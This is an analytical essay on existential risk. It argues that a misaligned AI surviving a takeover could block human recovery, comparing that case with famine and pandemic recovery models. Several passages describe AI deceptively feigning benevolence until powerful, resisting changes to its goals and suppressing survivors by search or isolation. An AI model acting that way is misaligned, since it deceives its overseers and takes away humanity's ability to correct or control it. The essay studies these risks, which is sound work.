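# Why a surviving misaligned AI could rule out the recovery that other catastrophes allow

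## What makes a catastrophe permanent?

An existential catastrophe is an event that permanently destroys most of humanity's potential, meaning what people and their descendants could have done and become. Human extinction is the clearest example. Philosophers, and more recently researchers in AI safety and public policy, study these events separately from other disasters because ordinary disasters, however many people they kill, leave survivors who can rebuild. Artificial intelligence (AI) is unusual among the possible causes because a nuclear war or an epidemic eventually ends, while an AI system that had caused a catastrophe might still be running afterwards and might interfere with whatever the survivors tried to build.

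In *Existential Risks* (2002), the philosopher Nick Bostrom sorted dangers by how many people they affect and whether the victims can recover. A person can recover from a car theft but not from a fatal crash, and a people can recover from a recession but not from a genocide. He thought humanity could eventually recover from a world war fought with conventional weapons, or even from a Nazi-style empire that lasted ten years. He reserved the term "existential risk" for dangers that would wipe out the intelligent life that began on Earth or "permanently and drastically curtail its potential".

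In his 2013 restatement, Bostrom refers to *premature* extinction and to potential for *desirable* development, and both adjectives matter. Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, points out that humanity will die out eventually, whatever anyone does, if only because the universe will run down, so the catastrophe lies in dying out early. She also doesn't count it as a catastrophe in itself if other beings, as intelligent and sentient as humans, one day take humanity's place.

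Ord (2020), in *The Precipice*, uses nearly the same idea and expressly excludes new dark ages, however terrible. He divides existential catastrophes into those that permanently leave a world without people, a world without civilization, or an "unrecoverable dystopia", where civilization survives in a terrible form that nobody can change. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, use a similar division for AI, but their third category is permanent disempowerment, in which people lose any meaningful influence over where civilization is going and any realistic way of getting it back.

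The number of deaths is a poor guide to whether a catastrophe is permanent. A war and the famine after it could kill seven of the world's eight billion people and wreck industry almost everywhere. This would be a collapse, meaning a large, lasting loss of population, industry and institutions that leaves some people alive. If the survivors' descendants had an industrial society again five hundred years later, humanity would have recovered, and the collapse would not have been an existential catastrophe. Recovery here means the return of a technological civilization that people direct. That civilization need not copy today's institutions or technologies, and Sienicki and Sienicki do not require this either.

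If the same war damaged the environment so badly that nobody could ever rebuild, people would remain foragers for as long as the species lasted, a case Ord describes in an interview with Fitch for the *Los Angeles Review of Books*. The war would then be an existential catastrophe, even with the same death toll.

Extinction does not require killing. If a pollutant left everyone infertile and nobody found a remedy, the last people would die of old age several decades later. Permanent disempowerment could happen without any early deaths. Sienicki and Sienicki describe institutions that hand more and more decisions to AI systems until people can no longer take them back, perhaps while living standards rise. They add that delegation alone does not make disempowerment permanent, because people may keep the right to decide and the means to replace the system. The term "existential catastrophe" covers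 premature extinction, irreversible collapse and permanent disempowerment.

That condition is hard to apply because nobody can observe permanence. Greaves gives the example of a totalitarian regime that takes over the world with the help of AI. An observer writing soon afterwards would naturally call it an existential catastrophe, yet there would still be some chance, however small, that the regime would fall. Calling a loss permanent therefore means making a forecast over a very long period, and the useful quantity is the probability that recovery never comes.

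### Misaligned AI and AI takeover

A misaligned AI is an AI system that pursues goals its makers and the rest of humanity would reject. "Goal" means only that the system's actions push the world toward some outcome. *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities* (2026) similarly defines a system as misaligned if it optimizes for undesirable effects in the real world, and notes that a system's goals can differ from those its designers specified. In Bostrom's example, a superintelligence, a machine vastly more intelligent than people, is given a mathematical problem and turns all the matter in the solar system into a calculating device, killing the person who asked. The machine needs neither malice nor consciousness to do this, and *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) treats the belief that consciousness is necessary as a common misconception.

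An AI takeover is an event or process after which AI systems, not people, hold decisive control over the world. Many writers call this "loss of control", a phrase that can also describe a company being unable to shut down one of its own AI programs. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) distinguishes losing control of an AI system in this way from losing the ability to steer the world, which is what happens to people in a takeover. A takeover might happen in a week of violence or over decades of delegation, and it might kill everyone or no one. It is not permanent by definition. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) reserves the label "strict" for permanent losses of control whose harm nobody can contain, such as extinction, and calls less absolute cases "bounded".

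### Three layers of defence

Most harmful events come nowhere near killing everyone. *Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction* (Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg, 2020) explains this by three layers of defence. The first is *prevention*. People tend to avoid and discourage activities that hurt them, so most dangerous processes never start. The second is *response*. If a dangerous process does start, people can cooperate to limit it before it affects the whole world. The third is *resilience*. People live scattered across the planet, some of them out of contact for months at a time or with several years of stored food, and a small surviving group might rebuild. To cause extinction, a catastrophe must therefore kill everybody or prevent a long-term recovery.

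Cotton-Barratt and colleagues express the probability *p* that a given risk causes human extinction, within some chosen period, as a product:

*p* = *c* × *g* × *e*

Here *c* is the probability that the risk gets past prevention and causes a catastrophe, *g* is the probability that such a catastrophe becomes global, and *e* is the probability that a global catastrophe ends in extinction. The multiplication is ordinary probability theory and holds for any risk, so all the uncertainty is in the three numbers.

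Suppose a hypothetical risk has a one-in-ten chance of causing a catastrophe this century (*c* = 0.1). One in five such catastrophes becomes global (*g* = 0.2), and one in twenty global catastrophes causes human extinction (*e* = 0.05). The probability that the risk causes extinction this century is then *p* = 0.1 × 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.001, or one in a thousand. Halving any factor halves *p*, but equal absolute cuts have unequal effects. Reducing *c* by two percentage points lowers *p* to 8 in 10,000, while reducing *e* by two points lowers it to 6 in 10,000.

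For this reason, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues advise planners to ask which factor they can halve the most times. A factor close to 1 is usually a bad candidate. If a large asteroid causes a catastrophe at all, the catastrophe will almost certainly be global, so *g* is near 1 and working on it would achieve little. Money is better spent on finding and deflecting asteroids, or on securing food supplies for the aftermath. If the budget is large enough and each layer has a decent chance of stopping the risk, they would spend on all three layers, because the cheap improvements in any one layer run out.

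Cotton-Barratt and colleagues restrict *p* to extinction and set other existential catastrophes aside. This limits the formula's use for AI, because a world in which people lived on indefinitely under the control of machines would count as a success for the resilience layer. Letting *e* stand for the probability that a global catastrophe becomes permanent, through extinction or otherwise, fixes this without changing the arithmetic.

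### How the last layer fails

Cotton-Barratt and colleagues also classify risks by how they would defeat resilience. Some would kill everyone directly, which requires reaching everyone. A *ubiquity risk* is present everywhere that people are or plausibly could be, such as a burst of gamma rays that strikes the whole planet or a toxin spread through the atmosphere. A *vector risk* travels with people, as a deadly disease would if it incubated long enough to spread everywhere before anyone reacted. The disease would still have to reach submarine crews, people in shelters and isolated tribes. An *agency risk* reaches everyone because an agent, human or machine, deliberately seeks them out. Unlike a virus, the agent can work out in advance where people might hide and plan accordingly.

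Other risks leave survivors but destroy what they need to survive in the long term. A *habitat risk* ruins the environment, for instance by filling the air with dust that stops crops from growing for many years. A *capability risk* damages society itself. Civilization collapses and never properly recovers, and hundreds or thousands of years later the remaining people die in another disaster that an advanced society could easily have averted. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues leave open how likely a collapse is to be permanent in this way, and the historical and scientific evidence on that question needs separate treatment.

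Some disasters that leave survivors can be analysed in the same way as those that kill everyone. A disaster that killed 99.9999 per cent of eight billion people would leave about 8,000 alive. Extinction would then depend on the survivors' failure to recover, which formally makes the disaster an indirect risk. But Cotton-Barratt and colleagues observe that anything able to kill so large a share must have some way of reaching practically everybody, so an analysis of direct risks applies to it as well.

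They place five examples in the scheme, with one label for each layer of defence:

| Example | How it starts | How it becomes global | How it defeats resilience |
|---|---|---|---|
| An asteroid strike brings on an impact winter | Natural | Large (global from the outset) | Habitat |
| Terrorists release an engineered pandemic | Malicious | Cascading (many small steps) | Vector |
| A false alarm sets off a nuclear war and a nuclear winter | Accident | Leverage (a few huge steps) | Habitat |
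| A proxy war turns nuclear and civilization never recovers | Conflict | Leverage | Capability |
| An AI agent kills people to pre-empt interference with its objectives | Unseen (nobody knew of the danger) | Leverage | Agency |

Nuclear war appears twice because the same weapons could end humanity in different ways. If smoke from burning cities darkens the sky for long enough, people starve. If the climate is survivable, the danger is losing industry and institutions, and it may take centuries to learn whether that loss is permanent.

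The label "unseen" for AI is out of date. In 2020 it was based on the observation that no known machine-learning algorithm could behave in this way. The same paper defines a harm that developers foresee but do not intend as an accident, and that class seems to fit AI better now that there is a literature on the danger. This changes only the first column, and AI is still the only example of an agency risk in the last column.

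Agency risks include any agent that hunts for survivors, even a doomsday cult whose members would themselves grow old and die, so the class does not specify how long the agent lasts. An agent that lets people live but keeps them from rebuilding also does not fit neatly into the scheme, because it would seek people out, as in an agency risk, but do its damage by taking away a capability.

In the table's other four examples, the original cause ends. Dust settles out of the atmosphere, an epidemic runs short of hosts, and a war stops when there is nobody left to fight it. The survivors inherit a ruined world, but nothing in it is trying to prevent recovery. A surviving AI, meaning a misaligned AI that is still running and pursuing its goals after the catastrophe it caused, might be trying to prevent it. In the invented example above, raising *e* from 0.05 to 0.9 while *c* and *g* stay the same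 would make permanent loss eighteen times as likely, at 18 in 1,000. The example doesn't show how far *e* would really rise if the cause of the disaster were an agent that survived it.

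## How well could humanity recover from nuclear war or a pandemic?

Survivors of a nuclear war might fail to rebuild even though nothing would be trying to stop them. They might starve, or their descendants might never get beyond farming. If such a failure were likely anyway, a surviving AI would make little difference to how much humanity lost. Industrial civilization has never collapsed worldwide, so estimates of the chance of recovery rest mostly on famine models and simple arithmetic, and partly on evidence from smaller disasters.

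### Famine after a nuclear war

In a large nuclear war, hunger would probably kill far more people than the bombs, and many of the dead would be in countries that nobody had attacked. Soot from burning cities and industrial areas would rise into the upper atmosphere, spread around the world and dim the sunlight for years, causing a nuclear winter. Climate, crop and fishery modellers have simulated the weather after six hypothetical wars, used it to estimate harvests and catches, and calculated the calories available in each country in the second year, once people had eaten their stored food.

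| Soot (million tonnes) | Countries at war | Weapons used | Direct deaths | People without food by the end of the second year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | India and Pakistan | 100 of 15 kilotons | 27 million | 255 million |
| 16 | India and Pakistan | 250 of 15 kilotons | 52 million | 926 million |
| 27 | India and Pakistan | 250 of 50 kilotons | 97 million | 1.4 billion |
| 37 | India and Pakistan | 250 of 100 kilotons | 127 million | 2.1 billion |
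| 47 | India and Pakistan | 500 of 100 kilotons | 164 million | 2.5 billion |
| 150 | The United States, its allies and Russia | 4,400 of 100 kilotons | 360 million | 5.3 billion |

For the last column, the modellers assumed that international trade in food stops and that people eat half of the grain now fed to animals. Each country then feeds as many people as it can on 1,911 kilocalories each a day, and everyone else gets nothing. If people wasted no food, ate all the animal feed and shared the total evenly across borders, there would be enough for everyone even after the 47-million-tonne war.

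After the largest war, there would be too little food to feed everyone, however it was shared. Average temperatures over cropland would fall by up to 14.8 °C within two years, and in the third and fourth years crops would yield about 90 per cent fewer calories. Fishing could not replace those calories, because wild sea fish supply only about 0.5 per cent of the calories people eat.

The countries in the simulations had 6.7 billion inhabitants in 2010, so 5.3 billion deaths from hunger would leave about 1.4 billion people, or 1 billion after also subtracting all the direct deaths. The available calories fall by 99 per cent in the United States and Russia but by about 65 per cent in India. Australia does better than almost anywhere else because its wheat tolerates the cooling. New Zealand is also relatively lightly affected, and both countries could expect refugees.

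These death tolls could be too high or too low. The modellers left out hardier crop varieties, greenhouses, and foods that need little sunlight, such as mushrooms. They also left out shortages of fuel and fertilizer, radioactive contamination of food, and the extra ultraviolet light that would reach the ground. Another group of modellers expects burning cities to send up much less soot, which would make the famine milder.

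Even the worst of these cases leaves about a billion people alive. Michael Vermeer, a scientist at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, worked with an engineer and a mathematician to study whether an AI that controlled every nuclear weapon in the world could exterminate humanity. He reports in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* that it probably could not. Firing all 12,000 or so warheads at the places with the most to burn would produce less ash than the asteroid impact that killed the dinosaurs, and there are too few warheads to irradiate all the usable farmland.

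The fallout would still be severe. Luisa Rodriguez, in *What is the likelihood that civilizational collapse would directly lead to human extinction*, starts from an older estimate that a 10,000-megaton war would make about 30 per cent of the Northern Hemisphere lethal to adults. American and Russian weapons now total about 2,500 megatons, so she scales the figure down to at most 7.5 per cent. That area could include the homes of billions of people, since 95 per cent of humanity lives on a tenth of the land. Some abandoned nuclear reactors might also melt down. But Australia has only one reactor, and even an accident that contaminated as much land as Chernobyl did would affect about 2 per cent of the country.

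Rodriguez considers a war that kills 90 per cent of the world's population outright, wrecks infrastructure and causes a nuclear winter. She expects hundreds of thousands to hundreds of millions of people to survive the famine and fighting that follow, and she thinks extinction very unlikely. The estimate is rough, spanning three orders of magnitude, but even its lower end is far above the number of people needed to repopulate the planet.

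### A pandemic that kills 99.99 per cent

A pandemic leaves machines and farmland intact, so recovery depends mainly on how many people it kills. The influenza of 1918 killed between 1 and 5 per cent of the world's population. The diseases that Europeans carried to the Americas may have killed 90 per cent of the indigenous population. An engineered pathogen could in principle be deadlier than either.

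Suppose that a pathogen infects a share *a* of the world's *N* people and kills a share *f* of those it infects. Then

survivors = *N* × (1 − *a* × *f*)

If everyone in a population of 8 billion is infected (*a* = 1) and 99.99 per cent of those infected die (*f* = 0.9999), 800,000 people survive. If one person in a hundred escapes infection (*a* = 0.99), about 81 million survive, nearly all of whom never caught the disease. Once a pathogen is this lethal, the number of survivors depends much more on whether it reaches the last few communities than on whether it becomes deadlier.

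Vermeer's team found the same limit. They concluded that it is probably possible to design a combination of pathogens that kills nearly everyone it infects, and that an AI could release them so that they quickly reach the whole world. But some communities would isolate themselves as soon as they understood what was happening, and the attacker would have to infect those people deliberately or kill them in some other way, which a disease cannot do by itself.

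Recovery from a pandemic could be harder if the organism also attacked plants and animals, because the survivors might be short of food as well as people. In 2024 a group of biologists called for a halt to research towards making "mirror bacteria", whose molecules would be mirror images of those in all existing life. They feared that such bacteria could evade the immune systems of people, animals and plants.

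### Are 800,000 people enough?

Rodriguez also examines this more extreme case, in which 800,000 people survive a war fought with both nuclear and biological weapons. Survivors need enough genetic diversity to repopulate the planet. She puts the minimum viable population at 100 to 1,000 people, with a reasonable balance of the sexes, while Vermeer puts it at a few thousand. A population of 800,000 is well above both estimates, and even a group below the minimum would not be certain to die out. Rodriguez points out that today's 10 million Ashkenazi Jews descend from about 350 people who lived 600 to 800 years ago. The population has higher rates of several inherited diseases but has grown quickly.

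The survivors would also have to find one another. If they were spread evenly over the world's land in 80,000 bands of ten, each band would have to cross an area about the size of Oxfordshire to meet the next. Groups of a hundred would have to cross an area the size of the San Francisco Bay Area. Rodriguez thinks they could do this within a generation, since people would gather at rivers, roads and abandoned cities, and some would have radios or working cars. Her calculation ignores oceans and mountains, and it assumes that people want to meet, which they might not if they feared infection. But she doubts that thousands of groups would all avoid each other for a generation.

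Her argument against extinction rests mainly on a probability calculation. If *n* separate groups each have an independent chance *d* of dying out, the chance that all of them die out is *dⁿ*. The table shows the results for 800,000 survivors.

| Number of groups | People in each | Chance that a given group dies out | Chance that all die out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 | 100 | 99% | Practically zero |
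| 800 | 1,000 | 99% | 1 in 3,000 |
| 80 | 10,000 | 99% | 45% |
| 80 | 10,000 | 90% | 1 in 5,000 |
| 8 | 100,000 | 99% | 92% |
| 8 | 100,000 | 80% | 17% |

The two rows for groups of 10,000 show how sensitive the probability of extinction is to *d*. Rodriguez thinks 90 per cent is the highest reasonable value of *d* for a group that size. Extinction is very unlikely at that value, but the odds are nearly even at 99 per cent.

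Rodriguez's figures depend even more on the assumption that the groups survive or die independently. If there is a 5 per cent chance of a further shock that kills every group, the chance of extinction is at least 5 per cent, however many groups there are. She warns that her figures are too low to the extent that the groups share a fate. A nuclear winter would affect all of them to some degree, and traumatized people everywhere might find it hard to trust strangers. Still, most of what kills small communities, such as a drought or a poisoned well, is local and does not harm people a thousand miles away.

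She concludes that extinction is fairly unlikely with 800,000 survivors, and that it becomes more likely than not somewhere between 80,000 and 8,000. These are quick judgements. She reports spending about an hour on whether the survivors would be too scattered and another on natural disasters. She would also worry much more about survivors crowded into one habitable corner of Australia than about the same number spread over several continents.

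### Food, skills and energy

Most people alive today could not feed themselves without shops. Fit, well-equipped European explorers starved in places where local people lived comfortably, because they lacked local knowledge. Rodriguez mentions the Franklin expedition, in which more than a hundred men died slowly in the Arctic while the Inuit hunted nearby. But between one and two billion people live by subsistence farming and already know how to feed themselves. Even if a disaster killed half of them and nine-tenths of the rest lost their land or supplies, more than 50 million could probably keep farming.

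Everyone else would have some time to learn while living off leftover goods. Rodriguez calls this time the "grace period", a term from Lewis Dartnell's book *The Knowledge*. With several billion survivors, the supplies would run out within a year, and she expects a violent struggle over them. With 800,000, even the scarcest goods would in theory last 50 years, but many would spoil sooner, so she estimates a grace period of more than a decade. A smaller group would have more supplies per person, which would partly make up for its other weaknesses.

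After that, the number of people the land could support would depend on how they used it. Rodriguez cites estimates that it could support about 10 million hunter-gatherers with very primitive tools, or as many as 3 billion skilled subsistence farmers who eat little meat. Farmers can make fertilizer without industry, from manure, wood ash and crushed bones. With good tools, crop rotation and some chemistry, one farm worker could feed five other people, as in Britain after its agricultural revolution, freeing those five to do other work.

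Survivors could learn most of what they needed from books instead of having to invent it again. About 80,000 of the world's roughly 2.6 million libraries are in countries that have very dry regions and are unlikely to be drawn into a nuclear war, so many books would last for centuries even if nobody had prepared an archive. However, books do not preserve everything. After Rome fell, people largely lost the ability to build in concrete and did not regain it until 1824, even though the Pantheon was still standing.

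Small populations are especially prone to this kind of loss. Most pupils end up slightly worse than their teachers, and a craft survives because occasionally a pupil turns out better. A large population always has a few such pupils. A village with one blacksmith may go several generations without one, and it may also be too small to let anyone specialize in making lenses or bearings. A group of survivors could therefore be large enough to reproduce but too small to keep its skills, let alone extend them.

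Metals look like less of a problem. A recovering society could melt down cars and girders instead of mining and smelting ore, as the first industrial societies had to. In the 1980s a machinist built a complete metalworking shop out of clay, sand, charcoal and scrap. Surviving tools would also save time. The first accurate metal screw threads took 200 to 300 years of gradual improvement, but someone who finds one in a workshop can use it to cut many more.

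Energy is a harder problem for survivors because people are using up the coal that is easiest to reach. The video channel A Happier World, summarizing a chapter of the philosopher William MacAskill's *What We Owe the Future*, considers a disaster that kills 99 per cent of humanity. That would leave 80 million people, about the world's population in 2500 BC, but with far better tools and knowledge. They would probably recover, perhaps after several centuries. Without easily reached coal, however, the channel says a population of that size would have an extremely hard time industrializing.

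A society short of coal could use other sources of energy. Charcoal burns hotter than coal, and a society with enough forest can keep making it. Water wheels and windmills can drive generators, but it would be hard to produce enough energy this way. A traditional windmill that researchers fitted with a generator produced a little over 50,000 kilowatt-hours in a year, while the average European uses about 40,000 and the average American about 90,000. A society that needed nearly one windmill per person would remain poor for a long time. If energy was so expensive that the population grew as fast as the economy, it might remain poor indefinitely. I expect a shortage of coal would delay industry by centuries rather than prevent it, but this is a guess, because nobody has tried to industrialize without coal.

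### What past recoveries can tell us

Societies have often recovered from terrible losses. The Black Death killed between a quarter and half of all Europeans in the fourteenth century, and Europe's population had returned to its earlier level two centuries later. In Hiroshima, the atomic bomb killed about 140,000 people and damaged or destroyed nine buildings in ten. A nearby bank reopened within days, and the city regained its former population within a decade. Recovery can also be very slow. The city of Rome did not surpass its ancient peak population until the 1930s, about 1,400 years after the western empire fell.

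*How long until recovery after collapse?* (Jehn 2024) discusses a larger sample of population declines among early societies, which supports the same conclusion. Recovery from most of these declines took 100 to 500 years, and the longest downturn lasted 2,000 years. The best predictor of a quick recovery was having been through more declines before. Jehn takes this as a bad sign for modern civilization, which has been through hardly any.

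All of these disasters were regional, so they are weak evidence about a global one. Morris, Heeney and Friedemann describe a plague that killed between a third and half of the people in China, the Middle East and Europe but seems to have barely affected Japan, India, sub-Saharan Africa or the Americas. As far as anyone knows, no collapse has killed more than a fifth of the world's population. Survivors therefore had neighbours to trade with and learn from. Hiroshima is the most misleading case. The rest of Japan could send food and workers within days, and Japan and West Germany later rebuilt with help from the United States, whose factories were intact, but no country could provide such help after a worldwide collapse.

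The cases are also a poor guide to industrial recovery, because most of them record how long the *population* took to recover in societies where nearly everyone farmed. A farming society needs land, seed and enough workers, but an industrial society also needs power stations, chip factories and thousands of specialists who depend on one another across several continents. There is no example of a society losing all that and rebuilding it unaided.

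How farming and industry first arose gives some indication of whether survivors would develop them again. Farming began independently in several parts of the world once the climate had settled after the last ice age, so it would very likely begin again, though Jehn notes that in the Near East established agriculture took about 2,000 years to develop from early attempts. The Industrial Revolution happened only once. Some historians think that the Roman Empire and Song-dynasty China came close to an industrial revolution, which would suggest that one was bound to happen somewhere before long. Others think that Britain had a rare combination of cheap coal, high wages and a culture of invention. A single case cannot settle this, because industry spread so fast that no other region had the chance to develop it separately.

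### How long would recovery take?

Guesses about how long humanity would take to regain industry after losing both farming and factories range from about 100 years to about 33,000. Even the longest is short compared with the lifespan of a species. If the chance of natural extinction in any year is a constant *r*, humanity's chance of lasting *T* years is approximately *e*^(−*rT*). The long survival of the genus *Homo* suggests that *r* is below 1 in 870,000. At that rate, the risk of extinction during a 33,000-year recovery would be about 4 per cent. The shorter record of *Homo sapiens* alone supports only a looser limit of about 1 in 87,000, at which the risk would be 32 per cent. At this more pessimistic rate, a 3,700-year recovery would carry a 4 per cent risk.

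These rates describe a species with many groups in many climates. A remnant might be more vulnerable, because it could be living in a single region when the next drought or epidemic came. The world would also be warmer than when farming began, and extreme warming could last for hundreds of thousands of years, long after the soot of a nuclear winter had cleared. A partial recovery also brings back the means of self-destruction, so people who regained nuclear weapons might use them again. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues call slow failures of this kind capability risks, and the natural extinction rate does not include most of them.

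Haydn Belfield, who has written a book chapter on collapse and recovery, thinks extinction after a collapse and a collapse without recovery are both unlikely, though he does not rule them out. In a comment on the script from A Happier World, he says a more important question is what kind of ethical and political systems would dominate the recovered world. They might be much worse than today's. Groups that survived decades of hunger by seizing other people's grain could found the later states, and those states could still rebuild industry. That would count as recovery, but if nobody could ever remove the new rulers, it could still be a permanent dystopia.

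The claim that humanity would probably recover is therefore several claims, some much better supported than others. Humanity would very likely survive any nuclear war that current arsenals allow, and it is fairly likely that it would survive a pandemic that left several hundred thousand people alive in different parts of the world. The population would then probably grow again, as it has after every earlier disaster. I think industry is more likely than not to return, because the survivors would know that it was possible and would have examples to copy. But the evidence is a single Industrial Revolution and a good deal of guesswork, so a confident figure such as 99 per cent would be hard to defend. There is even less reason to expect the new civilization to be a decent one.

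The obstacles to recovery, such as a nuclear winter or deeply buried coal, do not get worse in response to survivors' attempts to overcome them. People who find a way to store grain or purify water can keep using it and teach it to their neighbours. If most groups fail, the rest can try something else, and only one has to succeed. The low probabilities of extinction in Rodriguez's calculations depend on the assumption that one group's failure does not make the next group's failure more likely.

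## What changes when the cause of the disaster is still there?

An AI that was still running after the disaster could respond to what the survivors did. If people in one valley got a foundry working, the AI could destroy it and search for others for as long as it kept running. AISafety.info's *Defeat may be irreversibly catastrophic*, an introductory article on AI safety, bases its argument on this difference. A pandemic or a nuclear war would do its damage once and would probably leave part of civilization alive to recover, but an AI that took over for its own long-term purposes would go on reshaping the world to suit them.

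The article describes two ways a surviving misaligned AI could kill everyone who was left. It might kill people deliberately, because they could build a rival AI, or it might make the planet unlivable, for example by capturing all the sun's energy or changing the atmosphere. Even if people survived, AISafety.info expects their future to be much worse than what humanity could have hoped for. The AI's own civilization would be unlikely to make up for the loss, because joy and consciousness would probably not help it carry out its projects.

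The article goes too far when it treats permanent control as "an inherent feature" of such a takeover. An AI with long-term goals would have a reason to keep control, but its machines might break down or its goals might change.

Earlier writers used similar reasoning mainly to urge care before building such a system. In *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues (2010) warned that an unsafe AI might pretend to be benevolent until it was powerful, because it could not pursue its goals if people destroyed it first. According to Reason's review *Will Superintelligent Machines Destroy Humanity?*, Bostrom argues in his book that people must work out how to control an AI before they turn it on, since it will resist later attempts to change its final goals. Survivors of a takeover would face the same resistance with far fewer means of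 overcoming it.

*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) sets out a longer argument in six premises, from people becoming able to build powerful, planning AI systems to those systems causing an existential catastrophe by 2070. Carlsmith put the probability that all six premises are true at about 5 per cent, and raised it to more than 10 per cent a year later. The fifth premise is that some AI systems will seek power on a scale that permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity. The argument about recovery concerns only whether that disempowerment would be permanent, so it can start by assuming that a takeover has happened.

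### The argument in premises

Suppose that a misaligned AI has taken over and that some people are still alive.

1. The AI keeps running for as long as there are survivors who might rebuild.
2. During that time it keeps the goals it had when it took over, or adopts others that are just as opposed to human interests.
3. Preventing recovery serves those goals better than allowing it.
4. The AI is able to prevent recovery.

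*Conclusion:* the survivors and their descendants never recover, and the takeover is an existential catastrophe.

The conclusion that a surviving misaligned AI could rule out recovery follows if the AI generally does what serves its goals. The contrast with nuclear war also holds only if people would probably recover from such a war with nothing opposing them, and the evidence for that is only moderately strong.

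None of the premises is certain. If each had an 80 per cent chance of being true given the ones before it, there would be a 41 per cent chance that all four were true. The chance of recovery would be less than the remaining 59 per cent, because humanity could fail to recover even if a premise were false. For example, if the AI broke down after a thousand years, the premise that it keeps running would be false, but the last survivors might have died centuries earlier.

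Yudkowsky and Salamon's paper contains a well-known argument that an AI would keep its goals. Gandhi does not want to kill people, so he would refuse a pill that would make him want to. In the same way, an AI that could rewrite its own program would judge each proposed change by its present goals, and would usually reject a change to those goals. Yudkowsky and colleagues add that the AI must correctly predict what the rewriting will do. Gandhi, likewise, can only be relied on to refuse the pill if he knows its effects. In their example, an AI makes a million successive changes to its code. If each change carried an independent one-in-a-million chance of accidentally altering its goals, the goals would have only a 37 per cent chance of surviving intact. An AI that checked its work well could do much better.

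The motive premise is more controversial. Some mathematical results suggest that, for many different goals, an agent would tend to keep its options open, which is one way of having power. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) objects that this kind of power is not enough to support claims about an existentially catastrophic loss of human control. If we start after the takeover, we avoid part of this objection, because an AI that deliberately took control of the world evidently sought a great deal of power. But it might still have no reason to interfere with a few thousand surviving farmers. An AI could also cause a catastrophe without seeking power. Carlsmith points out that such an AI would not try to keep the power it had when people tried to stop it, so it is harder to see why they would fail to correct the problem.

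People also disagree about whether any AI could become strong enough to suppress the rest of the world. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) sorts expert opinion into three camps. The first expects extinction or permanent disempowerment, and thinks nobody could regain control of a superintelligence once it was pursuing goals incompatible with human interests. The second expects that the first state to build a superintelligence will gain overwhelming superiority, and perhaps keep it. The third expects AI to replace much human labour without ever allowing one actor to prevail over all others, so its members would reject the premise that an AI could become that strong.

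Bostrom's term for a power that could prevent recovery is "singleton". Amadori and colleagues quote his definition, which includes the singleton's ability to prevent any threat to its own existence and supremacy. Calling a surviving AI a singleton therefore assumes that it can prevent recovery.

A human dictatorship armed with superintelligence might satisfy the same premises. Amadori and colleagues doubt whether a state that won a race for superintelligence could stay internally stable, since its people might still turn on one another. An AI without human rulers would not have that weakness, although several AI systems might also come into conflict.

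### How a surviving AI differs from a passive hazard

The effects of most disasters fade, so survivors who have stored enough food can wait. Carlsmith observes that nuclear contamination is hard to clean up and contain, but it isn't *trying* to spread or avoid the clean-up. A working AI could repair its machines and replace those that survivors destroyed, so waiting would help them only if the AI eventually failed. How long it could last without human labour is a separate engineering question.

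An AI could last without an instinct for self-preservation. Sienicki and Sienicki note that scheduled tasks, stored memory and people's dependence on a service can keep an automated process going. The longer it runs, the more its effects can accumulate and the more often it can revise its actions based on what happened. They caution that a long-running process may be tightly constrained, so duration alone doesn't make it dangerous.

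A surviving AI could also adapt to what people did. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) treats this danger as unique to AI, because no other technology actively resists attempts to limit its effects. Carlsmith allows that pathogens and computer viruses come closer to this than nuclear waste does, but they lack the relevant kind of agency and intelligence.

Adaptation undermines the main reason for optimism about scattered survivors, which is that their groups would live or die more or less independently. In Rodriguez's calculation for 80 groups of 10,000 people, each with a 90 per cent chance of dying out, the chance that they all do is about 1 in 5,000. If an AI has an even chance of developing a way to find people, perhaps from the heat of their fires, and could then destroy any given group with 99.9 per cent reliability, the chance that all 80 die out rises to about 46 per cent. Most of the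 increase arises because the same method works against every group, whereas a drought that kills one group does not make later droughts more likely to reach the others.

The AI could also act before the survivors became dangerous, because rebuilding takes a long time and much of it is hard to hide. If 10,000 people doubled their number every 50 years, they would need about 500 years to reach 10 million, and in that time they would clear forests, light towns and perhaps use radios. An AI that inspected the area every 25 years would have twenty chances to notice. Even if each independent inspection had only a one-in-five chance of finding the survivors, they would have about a 1 per cent chance of escaping all twenty.

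A misaligned AI might not have to kill any survivors to stop them from rebuilding. Sienicki and Sienicki write that a society can keep its equipment and expertise and still lose the ability to bring them together where they are needed. An AI that cut roads and jammed radios could keep villages too isolated to support an industry, while leaving each one enough land to feed itself.

These advantages depend on the AI's competence. Sienicki and Sienicki say that anyone who proposes a scenario in which a system successfully adapts to human opposition must explain why it would be able to. An AI that was excellent at designing software might be bad at searching mountains for survivors, especially if the takeover had wrecked its satellites and factories. The survivors could adapt too, perhaps by learning to avoid lights and radios, although they would find it hard to industrialize without either.

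### An illustrative model of recovery

A simple model shows how much the chance of recovery depends on these assumptions. Its rates are invented for illustration and constant over time. A rate of 0.5 per century means an event would take two centuries on average if nothing else happened first.

Survivors whom nothing opposes either recover, at rate *a*, or die out, at rate *b*. Whichever comes first settles the outcome, so

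chance of recovery = *a* / (*a* + *b*)

If *a* = 0.5 and *b* = 0.01, the chance of recovery is 0.5 / 0.51, or 98 per cent. This value of *a* gives an average wait of two centuries, which is within the 100 to 500 years that most early societies took to recover their numbers. The value of *b* is equivalent to an extinction risk of 1 in 10,000 per year. The record of *Homo sapiens* suggests that the natural risk is at most 1 in 87,000 per year, and the rate used here is nearly nine times that limit to allow for the fragility of the survivors. The evidence on industrial recovery does not justify a figure as high as 98 per cent, but starting high makes the effect of the AI easy to see.

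With a surviving AI, three events can come first. The survivors may break through, by defeating the AI or rebuilding in spite of it, at rate *a*′. They may die out, at rate *b*′. Or the AI may fail, at rate *f*, after which the survivors are unopposed and the first formula applies. Adding the two ways of recovering gives

chance of recovery = (*a*′ + *f* × *a* / (*a* + *b*)) / (*a*′ + *b*′ + *f*)

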